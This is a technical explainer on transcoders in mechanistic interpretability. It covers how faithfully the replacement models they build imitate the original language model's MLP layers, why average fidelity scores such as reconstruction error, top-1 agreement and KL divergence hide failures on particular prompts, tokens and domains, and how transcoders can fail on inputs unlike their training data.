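# How transcoder replacement fidelity varies across prompts, tokens and domains

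## Transcoders, replacement models and the measures of fidelity

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer of a language model in a form that people can understand. An MLP layer is a block of artificial neurons that often respond to many unrelated concepts. A transcoder usually has far more units than the MLP layer it imitates but uses only a few at a time, and many of its units respond to something recognisable, such as Polish surnames. Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder produces a replacement model, which approximates the original and is easier to interpret. Fidelity is how closely the replacement model matches the original. It matters because researchers in mechanistic interpretability use transcoders to explain a model's outputs from its internal computation, and an explanation drawn from the replacement model holds for the original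 only to the extent that the two compute the same thing.

### The layer a transcoder replaces

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it then updates layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each part of a layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. A layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP, which processes each token's vector on its own. For one token at layer $l$:

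$$x^{l}_{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}^{l}(x^{l}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l}_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{l}_{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The MLPs are hard to interpret because of those overloaded neurons. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites a vector inside the model as a sum of a few learned directions, or features, each of which tends to have a recognisable meaning. This makes the vector easier to interpret, but it helps less with understanding how an MLP computes one vector from another. A typical SAE feature mixes many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a connection measured on one input may not hold on another.

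Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed to replace the MLP itself. Two other groups had already floated the idea, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", without exploring it in detail. The transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

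Each feature owns one row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder row sets how strongly the feature fires on $x$, and the ReLU function turns any negative result into zero. The decoder column is the vector that the feature contributes to the output, scaled by its activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

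where the first term is the squared distance between the real MLP output and the imitation. The second term adds up the activations, so that every active feature costs something, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. An SAE has the same anatomy but a different target, namely the very vector it took in.

Google's Gemma 3 4B model has 10,240 neurons in each MLP. One open-source transcoder for it has about 262,000 features, of which about 47 are active on an average token, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Researchers call this average number of active features L0.

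This design makes the connections between features simple to compute. On a given token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is $z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder vector and $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder vector. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt, since the dot product comes from the trained weights and is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on features whose triggering text they had chosen not to look at. In GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model, they traced one feature back to others for surnames, years, an opening bracket and semicolons. They guessed that it fired on semicolons inside citations, and confirmed this by checking. Chains of connected features like this one are called circuits. In the same paper, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on accuracy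 at a given sparsity, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate on the transcoders alone.

Later work mostly changes how the network enforces sparsity, partly because a penalty on activations also shrinks those that should be large. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main alternatives. JumpReLU sets each feature to zero below its own learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

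### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads from and writes to a single layer, as in the equations above. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^{\ell}$ for the true MLP output and $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations,

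$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The reconstruction $\hat{y}^{5}$ therefore draws on features from layers 1 to 5, each through a decoder matrix made for that pair of layers. A PLT keeps only the term $\ell' = \ell$. The CLT's loss sums over all layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

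Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of active features.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can represent the same computation quite differently. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in the PLT version, in which successive layers amplify the same signal. The CLT collapsed the whole path into features at layer 1. This makes the explanation shorter, but gives it a causal structure that the original model does not have. The CLT also needs about L/2 times as many decoder weights for a model with L layers.

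### Running the replacement

A replacement model starts from the same token vectors as the original and applies attention in the usual way, but uses transcoder outputs in place of MLP outputs. The two models diverge from the second layer on, because attention and the next encoder both operate on a slightly altered residual stream, and a feature may fail to activate where it should. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their transcoders were trained only on the original model's activations, so the replacement model runs them on a different kind of input, and reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer.

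*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three protocols for this test. In the *error-propagating* protocol, just described, each encoder reads the drifted stream. The two gentler protocols are *clean-input*, in which each encoder reads the stream as the original model computed it, and *single-layer*, in which a transcoder replaces only one MLP at a time. A replacement that copied every MLP's computation exactly would score about the same on all three, but real replacements may not, so a fidelity figure means little unless the protocol is stated.

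Uncorrected errors can be visible in generated images. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders simultaneously. The resulting images keep the composition and style of the original model's, and the differences are concentrated in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Researchers can remove the drift for a single fixed prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a local replacement model that holds the attention patterns and normalisation statistics (the factors by which the model rescales its vectors) at their values from the original model's run on that prompt, and adds back the error of each reconstruction. By construction, it reproduces the original's activations on that prompt exactly.

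An attribution graph shows what the local replacement model computes on the prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the leading output logits and the errors, with one error node for each layer and token. Its edges give the linear effect of one node on another. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past one.

### Three measures of fidelity

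**Normalised reconstruction error**, or fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), compares a layer's true output $y$ with its reconstruction $\hat{y}$. Zhuo and colleagues define it for layer $l$ as

$$\text{FVU}^{l} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^{l} - \hat{y}^{l} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^{l} - \bar{y}^{l} \rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\bar{y}^{l}$ is the layer's average output. The denominator is the error of a lazy imitation that gives the same average vector for every token. Take a single token with $y = (5, 1, 2)$, a layer average of $(1, 1, -1)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{y} = (4, 1, 4)$. The squared error is $1 + 0 + 4 = 5$, the squared distance from the average is $16 + 0 + 9 = 25$, and the FVU is 0.2, or 20%. Zero is perfect and 1 is no better than the lazy imitation. Scores above 1 do occur: Shabalin and Piotrowski got one on Gemma 3 4B when they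 kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and corrected nothing else.

**Top-1 agreement** compares predictions. If $p_n$ is the original's next-token distribution at position $n$ and $q_n$ the replacement's, it is the share of positions where both rank the same token first:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_t p_n(t) = \arg\max_t q_n(t)\right]$$

**KL divergence** compares the two distributions in full, and is zero when they are equal:

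$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Suppose the prompt is "She poured herself a cup of" and the original model gives tea, coffee and milk, the only possible continuations, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A first replacement gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks coffee first, so top-1 agreement on this prompt is 0, yet the KL divergence is only $0.5\ln 1.25 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.02$. A second replacement gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. It ranks tea first, so top-1 agreement is 1, but the KL divergence is $0.5\ln 0.56 + 0.4\ln 8 + 0.1\ln 2 \approx 0.61$ because the probability of coffee is far too low. Which replacement is better depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's most likely token or its uncertainty.

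The order of $p$ and $q$ also matters. Swapping them for the second replacement gives 0.39. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) puts the original first in a test of a related sparse method. That order is the more natural choice here because it weights each token by the probability the original gave it.

Top-1 agreement can overstate fidelity because much of ordinary text is easy to predict. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found that a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the base model ranked the same token first at about 61% of positions, even with no adapter to bridge the difference between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count only prompts where the original model predicts the right token with less than 80% confidence.

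Dunefsky and colleagues used a fourth measure, the increase in the model's next-token prediction loss when one MLP is replaced by its transcoder. The loss is computed against the text that actually followed, so a replacement could in principle change many predictions, improving some and worsening others, with almost no increase in loss.

Of the three main measures, normalised reconstruction error (FVU) concerns one layer, while top-1 agreement and KL divergence concern the whole model. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two properties *reconstruction* and *replacement*, and they show that a method can do better on one and worse on the other. They passed the output of a sparse set of the most active neurons in each MLP through a small learned linear map, and got a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. They attribute this to transcoders reconstructing some things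 that do not affect the model's behaviour. The result is suggestive, but they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, which may account for some of its lead. Even so, the two properties can differ because FVU counts an error the same whether or not later layers use the direction it lies in, while the error's effect on the output distribution depends on whether they do.

### Token, layer, prompt, domain

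All of these measures are averages, and their values depend on the unit chosen. The smallest unit is a **token** at one layer, as in the 20% example. If a second token's output lies close to the layer's average, at a squared distance of 1, and the transcoder's squared error on it is also 1, its FVU is 100%. The mean of the two tokens' scores is 60%, but the formula pools errors and variances before dividing, which gives $6/26$, or about 23%. Tokens with large, unusual outputs therefore dominate the published figure.

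The next unit is the **layer**. Zhuo and colleagues average FVU over the 36 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, but in one of their CLTs the FVU of individual layers ranges from under 4% to over 40%. A **prompt** includes all the tokens and layers that bear on one prediction. Researchers draw an attribution graph for a single prompt and compute scores from the graph's error nodes. A **domain** is a body of text of one kind, such as chat or code. Averages often mix domains. Zhuo and colleagues trained and tested on a 5:2:1 mix of general pre-training text, reasoning traces and instruction data, and their main result is one number for the whole mix.

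The usual headline score pools many tokens, often across layers and domains, but a researcher tracing a circuit has one prompt and usually one next token to explain. How much can they infer about that prompt from a good average?

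## What an average fidelity score leaves out

A good average fidelity score limits how many prompts can have very low fidelity, but it does not identify them, and the limit holds only for prompts like those in the test set. Researchers usually choose by hand the prompts whose circuits they trace, so they need to know which kinds of prompts a published average covers.

### The published figures

Ameisen and colleagues, whose results later papers often use for comparison, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When this CLT replaces the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matches the original model's on 50% of prompts. The normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token,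 and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The 50% is a share of prompts, so a prompt where the replacement ranked the right token a close second counts the same as one where it produced nonsense. Ameisen and colleagues call this a hard test because a single error anywhere in the computation can spoil the result.

The error figures are averages over layers. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its average covers 17 layers. Its 11.5% error could come from seventeen equally good layers, or from two layers with an error of 50% and fifteen with 6.4%. A spread that wide is realistic, since Zhuo and colleagues found layers under 4% and over 40% within one CLT. The gap between 11.5% and 21.7% is also a poor guide to which model is harder to imitate, because the Haiku CLT uses nearly three times as many features per token and its training data included fine-tuning text as well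 as ordinary pre-training text.

### How the choice of prompts moves the number

Ameisen and colleagues built their test set from short sequences sampled at random from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, excluding its books. To remove "boring" tokens, they kept only target tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Each of these choices could raise or lower the 50% figure.

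Excluding predictions above the 80% ceiling lowers the measured agreement. Suppose that half of the original model's correct predictions lie above the ceiling, and that the replacement matches 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Agreement would be 72.5% without the ceiling and 50% with it, so filtered and unfiltered figures aren't comparable.

Testing only tokens that the original model predicts correctly probably raises agreement. When a model is wrong, it has often spread its probability over several candidates, so a small disturbance can change which one ranks first. Correct predictions tend to have a clearer top candidate. The filter also excludes wrong predictions, which researchers often want to explain with circuits.

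Short sequences probably help too, because attention can carry errors forward from fewer earlier tokens. The choice of text probably also helps, because the 18-layer model and its CLT were trained only on pre-training text, and the Pile is text of that kind. Ameisen and colleagues print five randomly chosen prompts from the set. Three read like patents (one ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the target is "coupled"), one looks like film dialogue, and one concerns students working in a laboratory over the summer. The prompts they used to develop the method are very different, and include "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" and the start of the seven times table. The paper's case studies trace hand-written prompts like these, and an average over patents and dialogue is weak evidence of fidelity on them.

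Ameisen and colleagues computed the graph scores on only 260 prompts because each attribution graph takes a lot of compute to make. At that sample size, a 50% agreement rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 percentage points.

The choice of prompts also affects comparisons between published scores. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that its best CLT for GPT2-small reached 59% token accuracy with an L0 of 79, and describes this as consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. The score does not show that Goodfire's CLT is better than theirs, because the models differ and including easy tokens in the test set would raise the score by itself.

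Goodfire then traced a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT2-small should complete with a later year. The feature with the most influence on the completion "18" favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, but barely responded to the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. The researchers suggest that this may come from looking at one feature in isolation, since other features could compensate. The CLT might also imitate GPT2-small poorly on prompts about years. Its 59% token accuracy on general text cannot show which explanation is right.

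The other figure, 98.7%, is much higher. It comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a circuit analysis of how language-model agents handle memory, and is how often the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's top token. The researchers tested 50 prompts for each stage of the task, at the position whose prediction they wanted to explain. Prompts from a narrow task may leave little doubt about the next token, which would make high agreement easy to get. This is still a better test for the paper's purpose than a web-text average, because it uses the same kind of prompt as the circuits. But the researchers go too far in taking the 98.7% to rule out transcoder quality as the reason they found no "extractive" circuits in the smallest model, because a replacement can pick the same token as the original through different computations.

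### The same mean from very different prompts

Suppose a team tests two replacement models and gets a mean KL divergence of 0.10 for both. The *even* replacement has a divergence of 0.10 on every prompt. The *uneven* replacement has 0.02 on 95% of prompts and 1.62 on the remaining 5%:

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1.62 = 0.019 + 0.081 = 0.10$$

Suppose a replacement has a KL divergence of 0.02 on nineteen prompts out of twenty and 1.62 on the twentieth, for a mean of 0.10. If the original model is certain of the next token on each prompt, the divergence is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the replacement gives to that token. A divergence of 0.02 then corresponds to a probability of 98%, 0.10 to about 90%, and 1.62 to about 20%. The mean suggests a replacement that is always slightly unsure, but this one gives the token a probability of 98% on nineteen prompts and only about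 20% on the twentieth.

The mean does limit how many prompts can have a high divergence. KL divergence is never negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the mean is $m$, the share of prompts with a divergence of $t$ or more is at most $m/t$. With a mean of 0.10, at most 6.2% of prompts can reach 1.62, and the uneven replacement comes close to that limit. The limit applies to prompts drawn in the same way as the test set, but not to a prompt that a researcher wrote to provoke an unusual behaviour.

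The spread of the divergence also affects how a KL figure translates into top-1 agreement. The best evidence comes from compressed language models, not transcoders. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures how often compression, such as storing weights at lower precision (quantization) or setting half of them to zero, changes the most likely next token. This flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Training a model with quantization in mind, instead of quantizing it afterwards, cut the KL divergence to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its former value, but the flip rate only to between 0.55 and 0.77.

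Because of the square root, a few tokens with very large divergences add a lot to the mean KL but little to the number of flips. A compression method that spreads the same total KL evenly will flip more tokens, as happened with the models that had half their weights removed. In the example above, the average of $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ is 0.316 for the even replacement and 0.198 for the uneven one, so the rule predicts about 1.6 times as many flips from the even replacement. A team comparing the two on mean KL and top-1 agreement would therefore prefer the uneven replacement, even though it fails badly on one prompt in twenty.

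The rule is rough. The researchers preregistered a test that every family of compression methods would stay within 5.5% of the predicted curve, and the test failed in all eight models. The rule must also break down for very large divergences, since a token can flip only once. But whatever the rule's exact form, two replacements with the same mean KL can have quite different rates of agreement.

### Pooled and per-token error

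Reconstruction error has a similar problem. The usual formula pools the tokens before dividing, so tokens with large outputs dominate. The effect can be much stronger than in the earlier two-token example.

Take ten tokens at one layer. One has a variance (its squared distance from the layer's average output) of 1,000 and an error of 10, so the transcoder misses only 1% of it. The other nine each have a variance of 10 and an error of 8, so the transcoder misses 80%. The two ways of averaging give

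$$\text{pooled} = \frac{10 + 9 \times 8}{1000 + 9 \times 10} = \frac{82}{1090} \approx 7.5\%, \qquad \text{mean per token} = \frac{1\% + 9 \times 80\%}{10} \approx 72\%$$

Both calculations are correct. The pooled figure measures how much of the layer's total output the transcoder captures, and here one token supplies over 90% of that total. The per-token figure measures how well the transcoder does on a typical token.

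Pooling makes sense because large outputs change the residual stream most, so an error of a given percentage usually does more damage there. The per-token ratio is also unstable when the variance is small. A token with a variance of 0.1 and an error of 1 scores 1,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate the mean. The median avoids this problem and is 80% in the example.

For circuit tracing, however, the pooled figure is the wrong measure, because a researcher is explaining the prediction at one position from features at particular tokens. If the important token is one of the nine, the transcoder accounts for only a fifth of what the MLP did there, however good the layer's pooled score. Even a small output matters if later layers use its direction. The example is deliberately extreme. The gap in a real transcoder could be much smaller, and a team can measure it by computing both figures from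 the same data.

The choice of positions can have a large effect on the pooled fidelity score. Many language models produce unusually large vectors at the start of a sequence, and a single such position could contribute most of the total variance. If the transcoder reconstructs that position well, including it raises the layer's score. If it reconstructs that position badly, the score will be low even if the other positions are reconstructed well. Evaluators often drop the first positions for this reason, and a reader needs to know whether they did.

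### Domains that a random sample misses

A random sample can also miss a whole kind of text. Suppose that 1% of the data belongs to some domain, such as legal contracts in Portuguese, and that the transcoder fails on all of it. The probability that a random sample of 260 prompts contains none of it is

$$0.99^{260} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7%. For a domain that makes up 0.1% of the data, the probability is 77%.

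Even if the sample includes the domain, a failure there will barely change the average. A random sample of 260 prompts is expected to contain 2.6 from a 1% domain, and complete failure on that domain lowers overall top-1 agreement by at most one percentage point, much less than the 6 points of sampling error. Collecting 50 prompts from the domain by random sampling takes about 5,000 prompts, so it is more efficient to sample 50 directly from the domain and report them separately.

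The mix of domains affects the average score even when every domain is well represented. Zhuo and colleagues used a 5:2:1 mix of general text, reasoning traces and instruction data. If a transcoder had an error of 8% on the first two and 24% on the instruction data, its average error, weighted by this mix, would be 10%. A researcher studying how a model follows instructions would face an error more than twice the published average.

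### When reconstruction and replacement disagree

Each example so far has used one measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments are a reason to doubt that a prompt's reconstruction error and KL divergence always rise together. If they don't, a team could get different lists of worst prompts depending on which measure it used.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than a model's most active neurons on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for raw neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested several corrections, the simplest of which is a learned linear map. A fuller version adds a skip connection, which is a learned linear function of the layer's input, and the fullest also adds a learned vector for each active neuron. Across the models they tested, every corrected version had a substantially lower KL divergence than the transcoders.

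The transcoders had lower reconstruction error than neurons with the simplest correction, but higher error than neurons with a skip connection in the cross-model comparison. The additional correction terms reduced the neurons' reconstruction error without improving their KL. So whether the transcoders do better on reconstruction depends on how much correction the neurons receive, but they do worse on KL either way.

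Shabalin and Piotrowski tested on 200 batches of FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, and discarded positions 0 and 1 of each sequence. If these batches had the same shape as the ones used to train the corrections (32 sequences of 128 tokens), the test covered 6,400 sequences and about 806,000 positions, which is plenty for estimating a mean. But it covered only web text, mostly in English, and only base models, which have had no further training as chat assistants. The corrections had also trained on FineWeb, which may have given them an advantage over transcoders from other teams.

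A more serious concern is that the corrections are trained partly on KL divergence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares transcoders with a method that trains on KL, and it addresses the same difficulty by retraining both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with a KL objective as a control.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's result makes it plausible that the prompts with the worst reconstruction error differ from those with the worst KL divergence, because terms that improved one measure left the other unchanged. It does not prove this, since the result concerns averages. A team could check by computing both values for each prompt and measuring how well the two rankings agree. Until someone has done this for a given transcoder, a low reconstruction error on a prompt is weak evidence that the replacement model predicts the right token there.

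### What to report instead

The simplest addition to the average is a set of quantiles, the values that a given share of prompts fall below. Another is the mean of the worst decile, the 10% of prompts with the highest divergence. Here are both for the two replacements with a mean KL of 0.10:

| KL divergence | Even replacement | Uneven replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.02 |
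| 90th percentile | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 99th percentile | 0.10 | 1.62 |
| Mean of the worst decile | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The 90th percentile doesn't reflect the bad prompts, because they make up only 5% of the total and lie beyond it. The mean of the worst decile includes them, so it rises to 0.82. The 99th percentile also reflects them, but with 260 prompts it depends on the two or three worst, and another sample could give a very different value. The worst decile contains 26 prompts, so its mean is more stable.

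Neither statistic works for top-1 agreement, since each prompt scores either 0 or 1. The useful breakdown for that measure is by groups that the researchers define in advance, such as domain, token type or layer.

A single fidelity score can hide differences between types of token, as an example from image models shows. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP treats each patch of an image as a token and adds a summary token, which it uses to classify the image. When the CLTs replaced the MLP outputs for the summary token alone, classification accuracy stayed close to the original's, even with all twelve layers replaced. When they replaced the outputs for every token in every layer, accuracy clearly fell, and patch tokens in the early layers accumulated the most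 error. These results may be somewhat flattering, because the researchers describe testing the CLTs on the same data splits they used for training. Accuracy is also a looser standard than agreement with the original model, since the replacement can have the same accuracy while getting different images right.

Other recent papers break their results down in different ways. *DifFRACT* plots reconstruction error separately for each layer and for text and image tokens, but it uses data from the training buffer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* evaluates each of its transcoders under all three replacement protocols, which shows how much of the error comes from drift between layers. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports fidelity for each task stage and each of four model sizes, but within each group it averages KL over the 50 prompts and computes it from only the 100 highest logits.

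Fidelity scores should be reported with their sample sizes. If a replacement matches the original on all 50 prompts in a group, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 30 prompts for one of their graph-based scores. If a replacement does badly on 5% of prompts, a sample of that size would include none of them about one time in five. Positions in the same sequence share context and often share errors, so 806,000 positions from 6,400 sequences provide much less information than 806,000 independent positions would.

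Teams could avoid most of these choices by publishing each prompt with its score. This would take little extra work, since Ameisen and colleagues already use graph scores to flag prompts where their method does poorly, and that requires a score for each prompt. With a file of 260 rows, readers could compute whatever quantile or stratum they needed and look up the prompts most similar to the one whose circuit they want to trace.

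## Why a transcoder can match its training data and fail on other inputs

Training compares a transcoder with its MLP only on the text in the training set. Many functions match the MLP closely on that text but can differ widely from one another on other inputs. The sparsity penalty and the random initialization influence which of these functions the transcoder learns.

### Many functions fit the same data

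A transcoder's training loss is a sparsity penalty plus the average squared error over the inputs that the MLP receives on the training text. This loss does not penalize errors on inputs that never occur on that text.

Suppose an MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, and the second coordinate $x_2$ is 0 in every training input. A transcoder feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + w x_2)$ matches the MLP on all of them for any $w$. Since $w$ has no effect on the training error, training leaves it at its random starting value. If that value is 0.5, the transcoder outputs 1.5 on the input $(1, 1)$, where the MLP outputs 1. If a second training run starts $w$ at $-0.5$, the resulting transcoder outputs 0.5 on the same input.

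Real transcoders also depend on their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in random seed. They counted features from the two runs as a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder vectors. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, but in those with about a million, only 22,000 did, or roughly 2%. Between half and four-fifths of the matched features, depending on the transcoder's width, were what they call neuron features, which nearly copy a single neuron of the original MLP. In one of their two training set-ups, the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. The mismatch between runs doesn't prove that the two transcoders behave differently on new text, because different sets of features can add up to the same function.

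In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small model, with MLPs that are sparse by design, on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer fire on each token, so the true decomposition is known. They then trained a transcoder of the same width and sparsity on the middle layer. Its normalised reconstruction error was 1%, but the true neurons' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with their closest transcoder features, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees.

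Part of that gap may arise because the two metrics weight neurons differently. The error is an average over tokens, so a transcoder can get a rarely active neuron badly wrong without raising the error much, while the similarity counts every neuron equally. Text on which such neurons fire often would then have an error well above 1%.

### New text, a changed model and drifted activations

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which the transcoder trained. This can happen in three ways:

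| Shift | What reaches the transcoder | The MLP it should imitate |
|---|---|---|
| New text | Vectors from a kind of text that was rare or absent in training | Unchanged |
| Changed model | Vectors from a model that developers have trained further | Changed |
| Drifted activations | Vectors altered by the errors of earlier transcoders | Unchanged |

The most familiar case is text unlike the training data, such as chat transcripts given to a transcoder trained on web pages. The original MLP processes the new vectors as usual, but the transcoder may have no suitable features for them. Training on a broader mix of text can help.

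A **changed model** is a different problem, because the transcoder now imitates an MLP that the model no longer has. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* took a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and replaced only its MLPs with those of the base model from which it was made. This hybrid disagreed with the reasoning model about the most likely next token at 28.5% of positions, compared with about 39% for the full base model. Even a perfect transcoder of the base model's MLPs would disagree just as often as the hybrid, so training the transcoder on more text from the base model would not help. Training small transcoders on the difference between the old and new MLPs reduced the disagreement to 9.2%. Reasoning training changes a model a great deal, and lighter fine-tuning might cause less disagreement.

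**Drifted activations** come from errors that compound when transcoders replace several layers at once. They can occur even on the training text, and Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs were not trained on them.

The adapter researchers addressed drift directly in training. Their model has 28 layers, which gives $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) ways to choose which layers to replace. They could not train on every combination, so they added a *bridging loss*. It takes the activations partway through one model, runs them through the remaining layers of the other, and penalises any change in the final prediction. Without this loss, the error in the internal activations remained low, but the KL divergence rose substantially when they replaced only some of the layers. A small error at each layer is therefore not enough to preserve the prediction, since later layers may be sensitive to the remaining error.

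### A memorised data point

The next example involves only one layer and no drift. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, asks readers to treat it as a preliminary result, like something a colleague might present at a lab meeting. The layer to be imitated computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive values of each coordinate and one for the negative values.

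Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*, because it recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer contains nothing of the kind.

The datapoint feature forms because of the sparsity penalty. Producing the correct output for $p$ takes three of the correct features, one for each coordinate that equals 1, but only one datapoint feature, which saves two active features on 5% of inputs. If the three correct features fired on $p$ alongside the datapoint feature, the output would be $2p$, so training rotates them until they no longer respond to $p$. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determines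 whether datapoint features form. Without a sparsity penalty, training does not favour memorising $p$, however often it appears.

The transcoder is still right on $p$, but it gives wrong outputs on nearby inputs. For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose the other features stay inactive close to $p$. On $p$, the datapoint feature has activation $3 - 2 = 1$, which gives the right output. If the first coordinate rises to 1.1, the activation becomes $3.1 - 2 = 1.1$. The real layer outputs $(1.1, 1, 1)$ in the first three coordinates, but the transcoder outputs $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$. The transcoder makes each of these outputs depend on all three inputs, instead of only the corresponding input as in the real layer.

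Researchers can detect this with the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs at $p$ are identical, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices, each treated as a list of nine numbers, is $3 / (\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$.

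Two teams have measured this similarity in real language models. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) compared Jacobians on Anthropic's 18-layer research model and found that the similarity appeared to fall as transcoders grew. The paper also describes transcoder features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for sums like 6 + 9 that end in 5. A larger transcoder has room for more such entries, which could explain the fall in similarity, but the paper does not test this. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of about 0.3 in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

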